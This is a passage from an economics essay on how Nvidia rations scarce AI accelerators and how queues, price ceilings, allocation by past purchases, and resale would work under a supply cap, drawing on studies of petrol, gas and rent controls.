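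Patel put that belief to Huang, naming CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda as companies that Nvidia was known for helping with allocations. Huang rejected it, but earlier in the interview he had said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's support, and that Nscale and Nebius, two other neoclouds, would not be where they are. When Patel asked how this fit with treating everyone alike, Huang replied that such companies come to Nvidia with a business plan and sometimes need an investment to get started. He said that Nvidia doesn't pick winners, and that when it invests in one AI developer it tries to invest in all of them.

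Patel cited reports of Nvidia investments of up to $30 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion in Anthropic and $2 billion in CoreWeave, plus a guarantee to CoreWeave of up to $6.3 billion. Owning part of these companies gives Nvidia a reason to favour them, although the direct financial incentive may be weak. If Nvidia owned 5 percent of a company that gained $10,000 from an extra chip, its share of the gain would be $500, compared with the $20,000 margin it would earn by selling the chip to any buyer. That $500 might decide between two otherwise equal customers. A stronger motive would be to keep a customer from moving to a rival's chips. Huang regrets that Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic before Nvidia was able to, because Anthropic then used their chips, and he said he wouldn't make the same mistake again.

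This story need not conflict with a simple queue, although Mowshowitz thinks it does. A developer without money can't place a purchase order, and an investment supplies the money. An investor can therefore influence who joins the queue, even if it never changes the order in which buyers are served.

In 2024 Jonathan Ross, who then ran the rival chip start-up Groq, told The Wall Street Journal that customers feared Nvidia would delay their deliveries if it learned they were talking to competitors. Nvidia denied punishing anyone, and said that it won business on merit and that customers could choose whatever suited them. Ross's account is weaker evidence than a documented delay, because he was selling a competing product and described only what customers feared. But a punitive delay would be hard to prove. Nvidia judges for itself whether a data centre is ready, and a punished customer would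 see only a late shipment, in a market where many shipments are late.

The rule also depends on who runs Nvidia. A new chief executive could drop it, which is a risk for a government that leaves rationing to the company. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after the board learned of personal behaviour that broke its code of conduct, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. Nothing suggests that the queue changed in those eleven days.

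### The shortage in late 2026

A company that ordered Nvidia's B300 accelerator in late November 2026 could expect to wait 26 to 40 weeks, compared with 14 to 26 weeks for the GB300, which comes as a full rack. Most orders from the previous six months were not due until the second or third quarter of 2027. *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) takes these figures from the market researcher TrendForce, which was relaying a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times based on unnamed people in the supply chain. Nvidia does not publish lead times.

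Older orders for several server and workstation products were still arriving roughly on schedule. In a queue, the newest orders should absorb the delay, so this slightly supports Huang's account.

Many buyers, however, order from a server builder instead of Nvidia, and each builder has its own stock and waiting list. In *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026), a systems integrator says that Dell or MSI might quote 12 to 16 weeks for a machine that Supermicro could ship in about two, because Supermicro had taken the risk of buying certain models in advance. Other sellers told Martin of waits of up to a year, and one had to tell corporate customers that they might get no equipment for eight to twelve months. So even if Nvidia fills its own orders strictly by date, how long the final user waits depends on which builder it chose and what that builder has in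 stock.

In August 2026 Nvidia said that its customers' forecasts implied revenue would double in the next fiscal year, but that it could supply only enough for growth of about 70 percent. Analysts expected revenue of $411 billion in the current year. Doubling would bring it to $822 billion and 70 percent growth to about $699 billion, a shortfall of about $123 billion. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised its growth forecast to about 75 percent in November, which cuts the shortfall to about $103 billion on the same base.

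Martin reports that Nvidia called memory the biggest constraint and said prices had risen more than it expected and would keep rising. By August the company had promised to buy $160 billion of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. In the first years of the boom, the bottleneck was advanced packaging. Huang told Patel that the industry repeatedly doubled packaging capacity over two years, until people stopped talking about the problem. He expects other bottlenecks to ease in the same way and says that none in chipmaking lasts more than two or three years.

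The biggest difference between Nvidia's experience and a cap is that Nvidia can increase supply. If the forecasts are right, Nvidia will meet about 85 percent of demand next year while increasing its sales by more than two-thirds. In the running example, the capped supply meets half the demand at the list price, and suppliers aren't allowed to catch up. Nvidia has also reportedly made more accelerators by shifting manufacturing capacity away from gaming cards. Under a cap, the freed capacity would have to go to something else.

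### Why a seller might charge less than it could

The queue for Nvidia's chips shows that its prices have been too low to clear the market. Prices for its older chips give a sense of how much more buyers would pay. Faisal reports that Nvidia said in November that contracts for its Hopper chips, first sold in 2022, had been renewed at as much as double the original price. Mowshowitz argues that a seller who often can't deliver isn't dependable, however good its quotes are. Yet Nvidia has earned enormous profits with this policy, so it may be getting something in return for the money it gives up.

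One likely reason Nvidia doesn't charge more in a shortage is that it wants repeat business. A company that builds its data centres and software around Nvidia's chips is betting on what they will cost for years to come. If Nvidia raised prices in every shortage, more customers would design their own chips or switch to Google's. In the example, raising the price from $30,000 to $40,000 brings in another $10 billion this year. At the usual margin of $20,000 a chip, losing 500,000 sales in later years would cancel that gain. Holding the price down costs Nvidia little if the shortage ends in two or three years, but a lot if it lasts longer.

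A lasting cap would remove much of Nvidia's reason to hold prices down. If Nvidia can sell every chip it is allowed to make, and many more buyers are waiting at the list price, it loses nothing when an angry customer leaves, while a higher price would bring in more money every year. Nvidia might still have some reason for restraint if it expected the cap to end, or if it had to compete with other designers for a share of the capped output. If each designer had its own quota, Nvidia would have little reason to keep prices low.

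Nvidia also benefits from having many customers. Patel said the five largest hyperscalers provide 60 percent of its revenue, and several of them design chips that could replace Nvidia's. Huang replied that most of the chips they buy serve outside customers. Still, a neocloud with no chip of its own is less likely than Google to replace Nvidia's chips, and it gives AI developers another place to rent them. By pricing below the market-clearing level, Nvidia can direct some chips to companies that would otherwise be outbid, if it is willing to depart from the queue.

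This motive would probably persist under a cap, because Nvidia would still not want to depend on a handful of buyers who are also competitors. But a low price for everyone is an expensive way to help a few buyers, since hyperscalers that got 60 percent of the million chips in the example would also get $6 billion of the $10 billion discount. Nvidia could instead charge everyone $40,000 and help chosen neoclouds with rebates, loans or investments. It has already built up its investments of this kind. Under a cap, the list price might therefore rise while Nvidia continued to favour some buyers in ways that are harder to observe.

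Nvidia may also keep prices low because it fears antitrust action. American law generally allows a dominant company to charge high prices, but European law can treat an unfair price as an abuse of dominance, and a company as prominent as Nvidia might prefer not to test either. Low prices carry an antitrust risk too, because they create a shortage in which Nvidia decides who waits. Using that power to punish customers who buy from rivals would be a more serious offence in both places than charging too much. A cap on supply would strengthen both concerns, since each chip would matter more to buyers. It would also let Nvidia blame a higher price on the government for causing the scarcity. If politicians disliked the result, they could impose a price ceiling, which would legally require Nvidia to keep prices down.

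Finally, demand may fall, and a company that raised its price in a boom would then have to cut it, after the customers who paid the most had already signed. Nvidia has particular reason to want steady orders, because its commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November 2026, Shilov reports. Demand does fluctuate. The Taiwanese site TechNews (2026) reported that the rent for a B200 accelerator reached a record $6.11 an hour on 30 May 2026 and then fell, and traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted it would return to that level. Yet by the autumn Nvidia was reporting a shortage worth more than $100 billion.

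Under the cap in the example, only a large fall in demand would make a price of $40,000 a mistake. The clearing price drops back to $30,000 only if every buyer comes to value a chip at $10,000 less. That could happen if a treaty also banned large training runs or if investors lost faith in AI, but not in an ordinary dip. Nvidia would also no longer have to worry that new factories were about to end the shortage.

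These reasons explain a low price in a temporary shortage better than in a permanent one. The reason most likely to last is Nvidia's desire for many customers, which doesn't require a low price for everyone. So Nvidia's restraint on pricing since 2023 isn't a good reason to assume it would keep its list price at $30,000 under a cap.

### Orders that grow with the shortage

While the price stays low, buyers have a reason to exaggerate what they need. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997), the standard analysis, examines why orders swing more widely than sales as they pass from shops back to factories. One cause it identifies is the "rationing game", in which every buyer asks for more than it wants because the supplier gives each buyer the same fraction of its order.

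Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 chips to divide between companies A and B in proportion to their orders, and each company wants 80,000 at the list price. If both order 80,000, each gets 50,000. If A doubles its order to 160,000 and B doesn't, A gets about 66,700 and B gets about 33,300. If A orders 320,000, it gets the 80,000 it wanted and B gets 20,000. But B can inflate its order too. If both order 320,000, each gets 50,000 again, and Nvidia has orders for 640,000 chips from two companies that want a total of 160,000.

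Orders keep growing because each company always does best by ordering four times as much as the other. In real markets, companies limit their orders because they might receive everything they asked for. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that supply will be large enough to fill every order. A useful chip is worth $10,000 more to a company than its price, while a company loses $5,000 on each surplus chip. The companies then settle on orders of 200,000 chips each. At that point, ordering one more chip brings in an eighth of a chip if supply is short, which is worth $1,250. Since the chance of a shortage is 80 percent, the expected gain is $1,000. The 20 percent chance of losing $5,000 gives an expected loss of $1,000, so neither company gains by changing its order.

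The less likely it is that supply catches up, the more they exaggerate.

| Chance that supply fills every order | Chips each company wants | Chips each company orders |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 20 percent | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| 5 percent | 80,000 | 950,000 |
| None | 80,000 | No limit |

A binding cap belongs in the bottom row. In an ordinary shortage, a buyer who orders too much may end up with more chips than it needs when a new factory opens. Under a cap, everyone knows that no new factory is coming, so with proportional rationing, orders would contain almost no information about real demand.

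Nvidia could prevent some over-ordering by charging for orders. Suppose that supply is certain to be short and Nvidia keeps $1,000 for every chip a company orders, whether or not it delivers the chip. A and B then order 250,000 each and pay $250 million each in fees. If the fee is $2,000, they order 125,000 each and again pay $250 million each. Either way, Nvidia collects half of their combined $1 billion gain from the low price. With ten equal buyers, it would collect 90 percent. The fee reduces over-ordering by bringing back much of the price increase that Nvidia said it wouldn't impose. A deposit that Nvidia returned for undelivered chips would cost buyers only the interest, so it would reduce over-ordering much less.

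Nvidia could remove the incentive to inflate orders by offering every buyer an equal share, letting those who want less take less, and dividing what they leave among the others. If there are 100,000 chips and A wants 80,000 while B wants 30,000, B gets its 30,000 and A gets the other 70,000. A can't get more by ordering a million, and if B ordered more it would only get chips it has no use for. But Microsoft would find it absurd to be offered the same share as a small laboratory, and could get around the rule by ordering through twenty subsidiaries. The rule also doesn't account for how much each buyer values a chip.

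Huang's queue fills orders by date instead of cutting them all by the same fraction. This changes how buyers game the system but doesn't stop them. If A orders 80,000 chips a day before B does, A gets them all and B gets 20,000. Next time B will order earlier, perhaps before it knows how many chips it needs, and it may add some for the following year to be safe. Over time everyone orders sooner and in larger amounts. The exception for unready data centres limits this a little, because a company can't take delivery of chips it has nowhere to put.

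Under a cap, a queue might also never clear. In the running example, the backlog would grow by a million chips each year if nobody gave up. A company that joined after three years would have 3 million chips ahead of it and would wait another three years, about as long as some accelerators stay useful. Many companies would drop out before then, so chips would be rationed by the wait instead of the price, and waiting has its own drawbacks.

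The $100 billion shortfall that Nvidia reported may be inflated in the same way. Nvidia calculated it from customers' forecasts, which commit them to even less than orders do. Customers who expect Nvidia to plan its capacity around those forecasts have a strong reason to overstate their needs. The long waits and the price of renewing contracts for old chips show that the shortage is real, but its size is much less certain. A government would face the same problem if it set its cap, or planned exceptions to it, by asking companies how many chips they needed, as European governments did when they relied on companies' own emissions forecasts.

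### Rewarding past purchases

A vendor can divide its supply according to what each customer bought in the past instead of what it orders now. Carmakers have long done this with their dealers, a practice called "turn and earn". A dealer that sold 6 percent of the company's cars last season gets 6 percent of a popular model when it runs short. Ordering more doesn't increase a dealer's share, so dealers stop exaggerating their orders. Huang didn't list past purchases among Nvidia's criteria, but a vendor that trusts established customers' forecasts more than newcomers' would be moving toward this method.

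Cachon and Lariviere (1999) found in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* that allocating scarce supply by past sales makes buyers compete before a shortage begins. When demand is low and stock is plentiful, they buy more than they would like because each extra purchase earns them a larger share of supply in the next shortage. The supplier gains from the extra sales, largely at the buyers' expense.

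Suppose again that there are two companies. Chips are plentiful this year, and each company would ordinarily buy 50,000. Next year there will be only 100,000 for the two of them, each worth $10,000 more than its price, and Nvidia will divide these in proportion to this year's purchases. Suppose also that the first chip a company buys this year is worth $16,000 more than its price, and that this surplus falls by 32 cents with each further chip, reaching zero at 50,000. Each company will then buy 62,500 chips this year. The last chip is worth $4,000 less than its price, but buying it raises the company's allocation next year by two-fifths of a chip, which is worth $4,000.

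Since both companies buy extra chips, next year's supply is split evenly, as it would have been if neither had. The extra chips leave each company $25 million worse off. Nvidia sells 25,000 more chips and, at a margin of $20,000 per chip, earns another $500 million. A vendor that expects shortages to come and go therefore has good reason to favor the rule.

Grandfathered permits create the same incentive when a government keeps updating the base year. Under a lasting cap, chips are never plentiful enough for companies to buy extra, so the incentive is to take all they are offered. If company A has 60 percent of this year's chips and company B has 40 percent, they keep those shares every year as long as both do so. A newcomer gets nothing from the vendor, whereas under grandfathering it could at least buy permits from other companies.

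Established customers would also be afraid to decline their chips. If A skipped a year because it had no use for more accelerators, it would permanently lose its place, so it would take them anyway and try to rent them out. Nvidia could loosen the system by counting other purchases, such as networking equipment or software, towards a customer's share. But customers would then buy those products from Nvidia to protect their chip supply, even when a competitor's were better, and Nvidia would gain power in markets the cap was not meant to affect.

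## Fixing the price below what buyers would pay

Nvidia can end its policy of fixed prices at any time. A government that wanted chips to stay cheap under a cap could prevent this with a price ceiling, a legal maximum set below the clearing price. At a ceiling of $30,000 in the running example, buyers want 2 million chips but manufacturers make only 1 million, and sellers cannot legally charge the $40,000 at which demand would match supply.

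Economists' usual objection to a price ceiling, that suppliers respond by making less, has little force here because the cap already limits output. A chip costs $10,000 to make, so a seller that gets $30,000 for it still wants to sell all one million chips the cap allows. How much harm the ceiling does depends on who gets the chips and what buyers do to get them.

That holds only while the ceiling stays well above the seller's costs. From 1954 to 1989, the American government limited the price of natural gas that producers sold across state lines. Regulators made no allowance for the rising cost of exploration, and reserves fell from 18.5 years of production in 1966 to 8.5 in 1977 (Davis and Kilian, 2008, *The Allocative Cost of Price Ceilings in the U.S. Residential Market for Natural Gas*). The $10,000 it costs to make a chip doesn't include the cost of designing the next one. A ceiling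 just above $10,000 might keep output at the cap for a year or two and then leave buyers with outdated designs, which supporters of a slowdown might accept.

### How much of the discount buyers keep

If the seller allocates the chips by lottery and nobody can resell them, a $30,000 ceiling wastes the $5 billion calculated earlier. A lower ceiling wastes more because it attracts buyers who value a chip less, and some of them win. At $20,000, buyers want 3 million chips, and the average winner values one at $35,000, compared with $40,000 under the $30,000 ceiling.

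If the chips go to whoever will wait longest, and waiting costs every buyer the same, the cost of waiting cancels out the savings from the lower price, as the cost of pressing the seller did in the earlier example. The table shows both outcomes, with all columns except the first two in billions of dollars.

| Price | Chips wanted | Seller's profit | Lottery: buyers' net gain | Lottery: misallocation loss | Waiting: buyers' net gain | Waiting: rent dissipated |
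|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 (no ceiling) | 1 million | 30 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| $30,000 | 2 million | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| $20,000 | 3 million | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 4 million | 0 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 30 |

With a lottery, buyers keep half of what the seller gives up. With waiting, they keep none of it, however low the ceiling.

With a ceiling of $39,000, only slightly below the clearing price, the seller still gives up $1 billion and the lottery wastes $500 million. Glaeser (1996) similarly argues in *The Social Costs of Rent Control Revisited* that when a rent limit is only just below the market rent, more is lost because the wrong people get flats than because landlords provide fewer of them.

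Buyers keep half the discount only because demand in the example follows a straight line. Suppose instead that there are 100 chips, that 50 buyers value one at $200,000, and that another 150 value one at $40,000. At the clearing price of $40,000, all 50 eager buyers get a chip and gain $8 million in total. At $30,000 with a lottery, only about 25 of them win, and buyers as a group gain $5 million, so the lower price leaves buyers worse off overall. Demand for AI chips might well look like this, with a few developers getting far more from a chip than anyone else.

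### Whom the seller chooses to serve

A price ceiling leaves the seller free to choose among buyers who all pay the same price. The resulting shortages can be very uneven, as they were at American petrol stations in February 1974. Price controls were in force and the country was about 9 percent short of petrol. More than 90 percent of the stations surveyed in Connecticut and Massachusetts had run dry or were limiting sales, while Idaho, Montana, Utah, Hawaii and Wyoming reported no problems.

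In *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls*, Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer (2026) attribute this to the missing price signal. Normally, drivers in a market short of petrol bid up the price until suppliers send more. Under a ceiling, the price is the same in every market, so a supplier fills the one that is cheapest to reach, then the next cheapest, until the petrol runs out. A cost difference of one cent can redirect the whole flow. They estimate that misallocation during the crisis cost between one and nine times as much as the reduction in supply. The range is wide because nobody knows what drivers in the emptiest markets would have paid.

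The equivalent for chips might be order size, since one order for 100,000 chips is cheaper to handle than 500 orders for 200 each. Suppose hyperscalers account for half of demand at every price and cost slightly less per chip to serve. At $30,000 they want a million chips, so they get the entire supply. If hyperscalers value chips the same as other buyers do, this wastes $5 billion, the same as the lottery. If they value chips less than other buyers do, the loss could reach $10 billion.

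Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge that contracts and stocks soften such extremes. Nvidia also has reasons to want many customers, so it would probably not let a small difference in handling costs alone decide who gets chips. But under a ceiling Nvidia can favour some buyers without losing revenue, since the buyers it turns away would have paid no more than the ones it serves.

A price ceiling can distort which products a vendor makes as well as which buyers it serves. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of refineries that turn nearly all their crude oil into petrol, leaving little diesel or jet fuel, because the controlled prices make petrol slightly more profitable. A chip designer with a fixed quota of computing power could similarly stop making small inference cards if the ceilings left a little more profit on large training chips.

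### Natural gas and New York flats

Vendors who ration supply to businesses often start by protecting their existing customers. *The Theory of Allocation and Its Implications for Marketing and Industrial Structure* (1991) reports that several industries do this by refusing new customers and putting established ones on quotas.

American gas companies did something similar in the 1970s. They cut supplies to industrial customers first, kept supplying homes that already had gas, and refused to connect many new ones. Households couldn't buy a gas connection from a neighbour, so those that badly wanted gas couldn't outbid those that didn't much care.

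Davis and Kilian used the heating systems chosen for homes built in the 1990s, when anyone could have gas, to estimate how many earlier households would have chosen gas at the prices of their time. Between 1950 and 2000, demand exceeded actual sales by an average of 20.3 percent. In the three states with the worst shortages, homeowners with gas were much like those without it, which suggests that gas went almost at random to the households that wanted it. In the published version, Davis and Kilian (2011) estimate the misallocation loss at $3.6 billion a year, nearly tripling earlier estimates of the controls' net cost to American consumers.

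These figures cover only homes. Gas was also an industrial input, as chips are, but the study doesn't measure what factories lost when their supplies stopped. The losses from a chip ceiling also wouldn't last as long. A furnace runs for about 17 years, so many households were still heating with oil or electricity long after the controls ended. A chip wears out much sooner, though a developer that had rewritten its software for another company's chips might not switch back.

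The politics of the gas controls may be a closer parallel. Senators from the Northeast and Midwest were the controls' main supporters, but their voters bore a disproportionate share of the cost. AI start-ups could likewise campaign for cheap chips and then find that the vendor had none to sell them.

Housing provides evidence from a market where people already hold what others want. *The Misallocation of Housing Under Rent Control* (Glaeser and Luttmer, 2003) compares how different demographic groups live in New York, which controls rents, and in places that don't. If older couples elsewhere usually move to smaller apartments once their children leave, but those in New York stay, some large apartments are probably going to the wrong people. The paper finds that a significant fraction of New York's apartments were misallocated. Glaeser and Luttmer's 1997 working paper put the cost at about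 $200 per apartment a year. The method assumes that New Yorkers would otherwise choose as people elsewhere do, so its results are less certain than those from comparing the same country's gas customers before and after deregulation.

### Paying with time

*A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (Barzel, 1974) analyses what happens when a cheap good goes to whoever waits for it. The queue grows until the wait discourages enough people. Each buyer therefore gives up time as well as money, and the time is lost rather than passed to the seller.

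A queue can also send chips to buyers who value them less, if waiting costs some buyers more than others. Suppose a chip is worth $45,000 to a start-up that loses $1,000 for every week it waits, and $36,000 to a large cloud company that loses only $300 a week because it has plenty of older chips. At a price of $30,000, the start-up will wait up to 15 weeks and the cloud company up to 20. If the wait reaches 18 weeks, the start-up drops out and the cloud company gets the chip.

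California's petrol stations offered a way to measure how much drivers valued the time they spent waiting. In 1979 and 1980, federal rules set different price limits for different sellers, so stations in the same area charged different prices, according to the government report *Market behavior under partial price controls*. In February 1980, one Exxon station in Orange County sold unleaded at $1.10 a gallon, about 10 cents less than most nearby stations, and often had a queue, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oops, southern California's gas lines are back*.

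The economists Robert Deacon and Jon Sonstelie used this situation in a 1985 study. Drivers that spring could queue for cheap petrol or pay more and fill up at once (*Value of Time*, in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, 2024). From the choices of 170 drivers at neighbouring stations, Deacon and Sonstelie estimated that people valued their time at about 78 percent of their gross wage (Wolff, *Value of time*, 2014).

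At that rate, a driver who earned $8 an hour would value an hour at $6.24. Saving a dime a gallon on 15 gallons would be worth a wait of about 14 minutes to that driver, but less than 6 minutes to one who earned $20 an hour. The cheap petrol therefore tended to go to people whose time was worth less, whether or not they needed petrol more. The 78 percent figure may be too high, since some drivers pay to avoid the irritation of a queue as well as the lost time. Wolff's own estimate, based on how fast people drive when petrol prices change, is about 50 percent.

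Waiting can even waste more than buyers save. A driver waits just as long to buy 5 gallons as 15, so people buy more on each visit, and the queue lengthens until it uses up the savings on the larger purchase too. Changing when they fill up also inconveniences drivers. *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting* (Deacon and Sonstelie, 1989) estimated that drivers wasted the equivalent of 116 percent of what the price controls transferred to them from suppliers. If chip buyers did the same at a $30,000 ceiling, they would waste $11.6 billion to save $10 billion.

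That is probably too pessimistic for chips. A driver in a queue can't do anything else, but a company's staff can keep working while its order with Nvidia waits to be filled. Waiting costs the company money if its data centre stands empty, its deposit earns no interest, or the chips arrive after it has dropped the project they were for. If joining the queue cost nothing, the chips would go to the companies that could plan furthest ahead, and less of the $10 billion would be wasted.

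The waste would be greater if the vendor served whoever was ready first. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* extends Barzel's analysis to settlers who raced for free land. Using data on more than 73,000 claims, it finds that they raced faster where the land was better, which used up some of the land's value. Chip buyers could race in a similar way by building data centres and paying for power months before any chips could arrive.

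### Ways round the ceiling

A seller that can't raise the price of one product can insist that customers buy another with it. When demand for Toyota's Prius hybrid exceeded supply between 2004 and 2006, Toyota refused to charge its dealers more. Davis and Kilian report that the dealers bundled the cars with undercoating, stereo upgrades and roof racks, and that their markup averaged $2,300.

Nvidia could tie its chips to networking equipment or software. Suppose the ceiling is $30,000 and a buyer would pay $40,000 for a chip, so the scarcity rent is $10,000. If Nvidia sells the chip only with a network switch that costs $6,000 to make and is worth $2,000 to the buyer, it can charge $12,000 for the switch and make a $6,000 profit on it. The other $4,000 of the rent is lost because the switch costs that much more to make than it is worth to the buyer.

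If buyers would have bought the switch anyway, Nvidia can add $10,000 to the switch's price. It then collects the whole scarcity rent without waste, and the chips go to the buyers who value them most, as they would without a ceiling. Evading the ceiling this way can therefore do less economic damage than obeying it, although it defeats the law's purpose.

These bundles would be the hardest evasion to police, because Nvidia sells many of its chips inside larger systems. A GB300 comes as a full rack, so the chip has no separate price, and the rack needs networking to work. If Nvidia also sold the same switch alone, an inspector could compare that price with the one charged in the bundle. If it didn't, the government would have to set a ceiling for the whole rack, and a new one for each new design.

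It might base those ceilings on costs. Deacon's *An Economic Analysis of Gasoline Price Controls* describes how American rules tied increases in petrol ceilings to costs at each stage after the oil left the ground. Under such a rule, Nvidia would gain from reporting higher costs. Costs are also a poor guide to a fair price for software, since most of the expense is in writing it and another copy costs almost nothing.

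Sellers can also provide less for the same price. A review of rent-control research found lower quality in controlled homes, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *New Review Spotlights the Unintended Consequences of Rent Control* (2024). The association's members have an interest in opposing rent control, but landlords who can't raise the rent have less reason to pay for repairs. A ceiling on the price per H100-equivalent would encourage designers to leave out memory, whereas a cap alone would encourage them to add it. Inspectors could easily check a chip's memory, but they would find it harder to prove that Nvidia had become slower to repair its machines or answer customers' questions.

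Prepayment raises the real price without changing the invoiced price. If Nvidia demands $30,000 two years before delivery, a hyperscaler that borrows at 5 percent pays about $3,100 in interest, while a start-up that borrows at 15 percent pays about $9,700, which wipes out almost its entire discount. This would be fairly easy to police, because contracts record payment dates and the law could count the interest as part of the price.

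Equity stakes would be much harder to check. Suppose a start-up receives 5,000 chips at $10,000 each below the clearing price, a discount worth $50 million. In return, it sells Nvidia $150 million of its own shares for $100 million. Nvidia has recovered the full discount, but the start-up's shares don't trade on a public market, so an inspector would struggle to show that Nvidia paid too little for them. Nvidia already invests in its customers for other reasons, so such a deal would look ordinary.

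A side payment to a sales manager would be plainly illegal, but buyers would be strongly tempted to offer one. Davis and Kilian found no documented case of a household bribing a gas company, and noted that a household had little to gain. A company that gets 10,000 chips at $10,000 per chip below the clearing price gains $100 million.

Nvidia could also avoid a ceiling on chip sales by keeping the chips in its own data centres and renting out the computing, as Google already does with its TPUs. To prevent this, the government would have to control rental prices too. Otherwise, a ceiling meant to help neoclouds might turn their main supplier into a competitor.

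### When the highest bidder isn't the neediest

The best case for a ceiling is that bids depend on budgets as well as need.

Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity*, compared selling a scarce good at the clearing price with giving everyone an equal ration. Ideally, each person would get the average amount, adjusted for how far their need is above or below average. An equal ration misses this target because it ignores differences in need. A market misses it because it responds to differences in income. Weitzman measures each method's error by the average squared distance from the target, which gives the market an advantage of

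V(need) − B² × p² × V(λ)

V stands for variance, a measure of how much something differs from person to person. B is how strongly demand responds to price, p is the clearing price, and λ is how much an extra dollar matters to a person. The market does better than equal rations if the result is positive, and worse if it is negative.

Suppose the average share is 10 units, half the people need 12, and half need 8. Equal rations miss each person's need by 2 units, a squared error of 4. If differences in income push purchases 3 units above or below what people need, the market's squared error is 9, so equal rations do better. If people instead needed 15 or 5 units, equal rations would have a squared error of 25, and the market would do better with its error of 9.

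Chip buyers differ far more than this. One laboratory needs 16 accelerators and one hyperscaler wants 400,000, so equal rations for everyone would be absurd. They make more sense within a group such as university departments in the same field, which have similar needs but different budgets. Even there, a price ceiling doesn't guarantee equal rations, because the vendor could sell all the cheap chips to one department. *Does Rent Control Reduce Segregation* notes a similar problem with rent control, which gives no reason to expect that cheap flats will go to the poor.

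Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021), in *Redistribution Through Markets*, asked what a government should do when it can't see how much people value a good or how much they need the money. They found that if buyers are much richer than sellers, or the reverse, the government should tax the trade and pay the proceeds to the poorer side. They also found that if there is large inequality among the buyers or among the sellers, price controls may be best, even though they lead to rationing.

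These models are about people, but most chip buyers are companies. A company with little cash isn't poor in the way a person can be, because it can raise money from investors if they expect a chip to earn more than it costs. Its bid can still be misleading if lenders are too cautious or if it mainly wants to keep the chip from a rival. But a low price would give most of the benefit to the shareholders of whichever companies got the chips, and there is little reason to think they need the money more than Nvidia's shareholders do.

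Universities and hospitals fit the argument better, because much of the benefit of their work goes to people who don't pay for it. Suppose a chip would bring a hospital's patients $60,000 of benefit, but the hospital has a budget of only $25,000 for it. The hospital can't afford the chip at the clearing price of $40,000 or at a ceiling of $30,000. At a ceiling of $20,000 it can, but it has to enter a lottery with every company that wants a chip at that price, and its chance of winning is one in three.

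A grant would target help far more precisely than a price ceiling. If hospitals need 10,000 chips and are $15,000 short of the clearing price on each, grants totaling about $150 million would let them buy the chips. The extra demand would raise the clearing price by only $100. A ceiling of $20,000 with a lottery would take $20 billion from the seller and waste $10 billion.

A well-known theoretical argument for helping people with money instead of cheap goods rests on the Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem, the standard result described in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025). If people differ only in how much they can earn, and their preferences meet a technical condition, an income tax can achieve the best possible redistribution without interfering in the markets for particular goods. Weitzman replies to arguments of this kind that governments practically never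 pay the compensation. A price ceiling needs no budget, which may be why politicians choose it even when grants would work better.

An auction could supply the budget. As the earlier example showed, selling permits to chip buyers raises nothing if a single seller responds by charging $40,000. With a $30,000 ceiling, permits would sell for $10,000, the chips would go to the highest bidders without a queue or lottery, and the government would collect $10 billion, 1.5 percent of which would cover the hospitals' grants. This is probably the best use of a ceiling under a cap, but it depends on stopping tied sales. If Nvidia could add $10,000 to the price of the networking in each rack, buyers would again bid nothing for the permits.

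## Resale and rental of allocated chips

A company that buys a chip at the list price of $30,000 when others would pay $40,000 can resell it and keep the difference, which is 33 percent of the list price. This difference is called the resale premium. It appears whenever a vendor or a government sets the price below what buyers would pay, and it changes who uses the chips and who profits from the scarcity.

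### When winners can sell

In the running example's lottery, a million winners pay $30,000 each, and half of them value a chip at less than $40,000. If resale is allowed, these 500,000 winners sell to the 500,000 losers who value a chip at more than $40,000. On average, a resold chip moves from a company that values it at $35,000 to one that values it at $45,000. The trades recover the $5 billion misallocation loss, and the chips are again worth $45 billion to the companies that use them.

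The $10 billion of scarcity rent goes to the winners, not the vendor. A winner that sells its chip makes $10,000, and a winner that keeps its chip saves the extra $10,000 it would have paid a reseller.

Resale also attracts applicants who don't want chips, as it did in the FCC's lotteries, because a win is worth $10,000 even to someone without a data centre. Suppose each application costs $1,000 to prepare. Speculators would keep applying until there were 10 million applications, when a one-in-ten chance of $10,000 would be worth no more than the application cost. Applicants would then have spent $10 billion in total, as much as all the wins are worth. Without resale, only companies that value a chip above $30,000 would apply, and they would spend at most $2 billion. Resale would therefore save $5 billion in misallocation but add at least $8 billion in application costs, unless the organiser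 limited who could enter.

In a queue, resale rewards whoever orders first. A company can order chips it has no plans to use, wait its turn and sell them to someone further back. If a government caps the vendor's price but not the price of later sales, the vendor's first customers can collect the discount meant for users. Free tradable permits have much the same effect, except that companies trade them before the chips exist. Resale matters least after an auction, since most winners value the chips more than the losers do, but it still lets winners correct bad guesses and sell chips when their plans change.

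A vendor that keeps its price low to spread chips among many customers has good reason to forbid resale. If Nvidia sold 10,000 chips at $30,000 each to a neocloud that valued them at $36,000 each, the neocloud would gain $60 million by using them but $100 million by reselling them to Microsoft at $40,000 each. Nvidia would have given away the discount and would still depend on Microsoft.

### Gaming cards from 2020 to 2022

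Nvidia's RTX 30 graphics cards, which went on sale in September 2020, were scarce for well over a year. People stuck at home wanted them for games, and others wanted them to mine cryptocurrency. Nvidia's list prices stayed far below what many buyers would pay, shops sold out in minutes, and resellers used software to buy cards faster than a person could.

The table compares Nvidia's list prices with average eBay prices in the first two weeks of March 2021, from Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023).

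| Card | List price | Average eBay price | Resale premium (percent) | Cards sold on eBay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | $1,320 | 231 | 325 |
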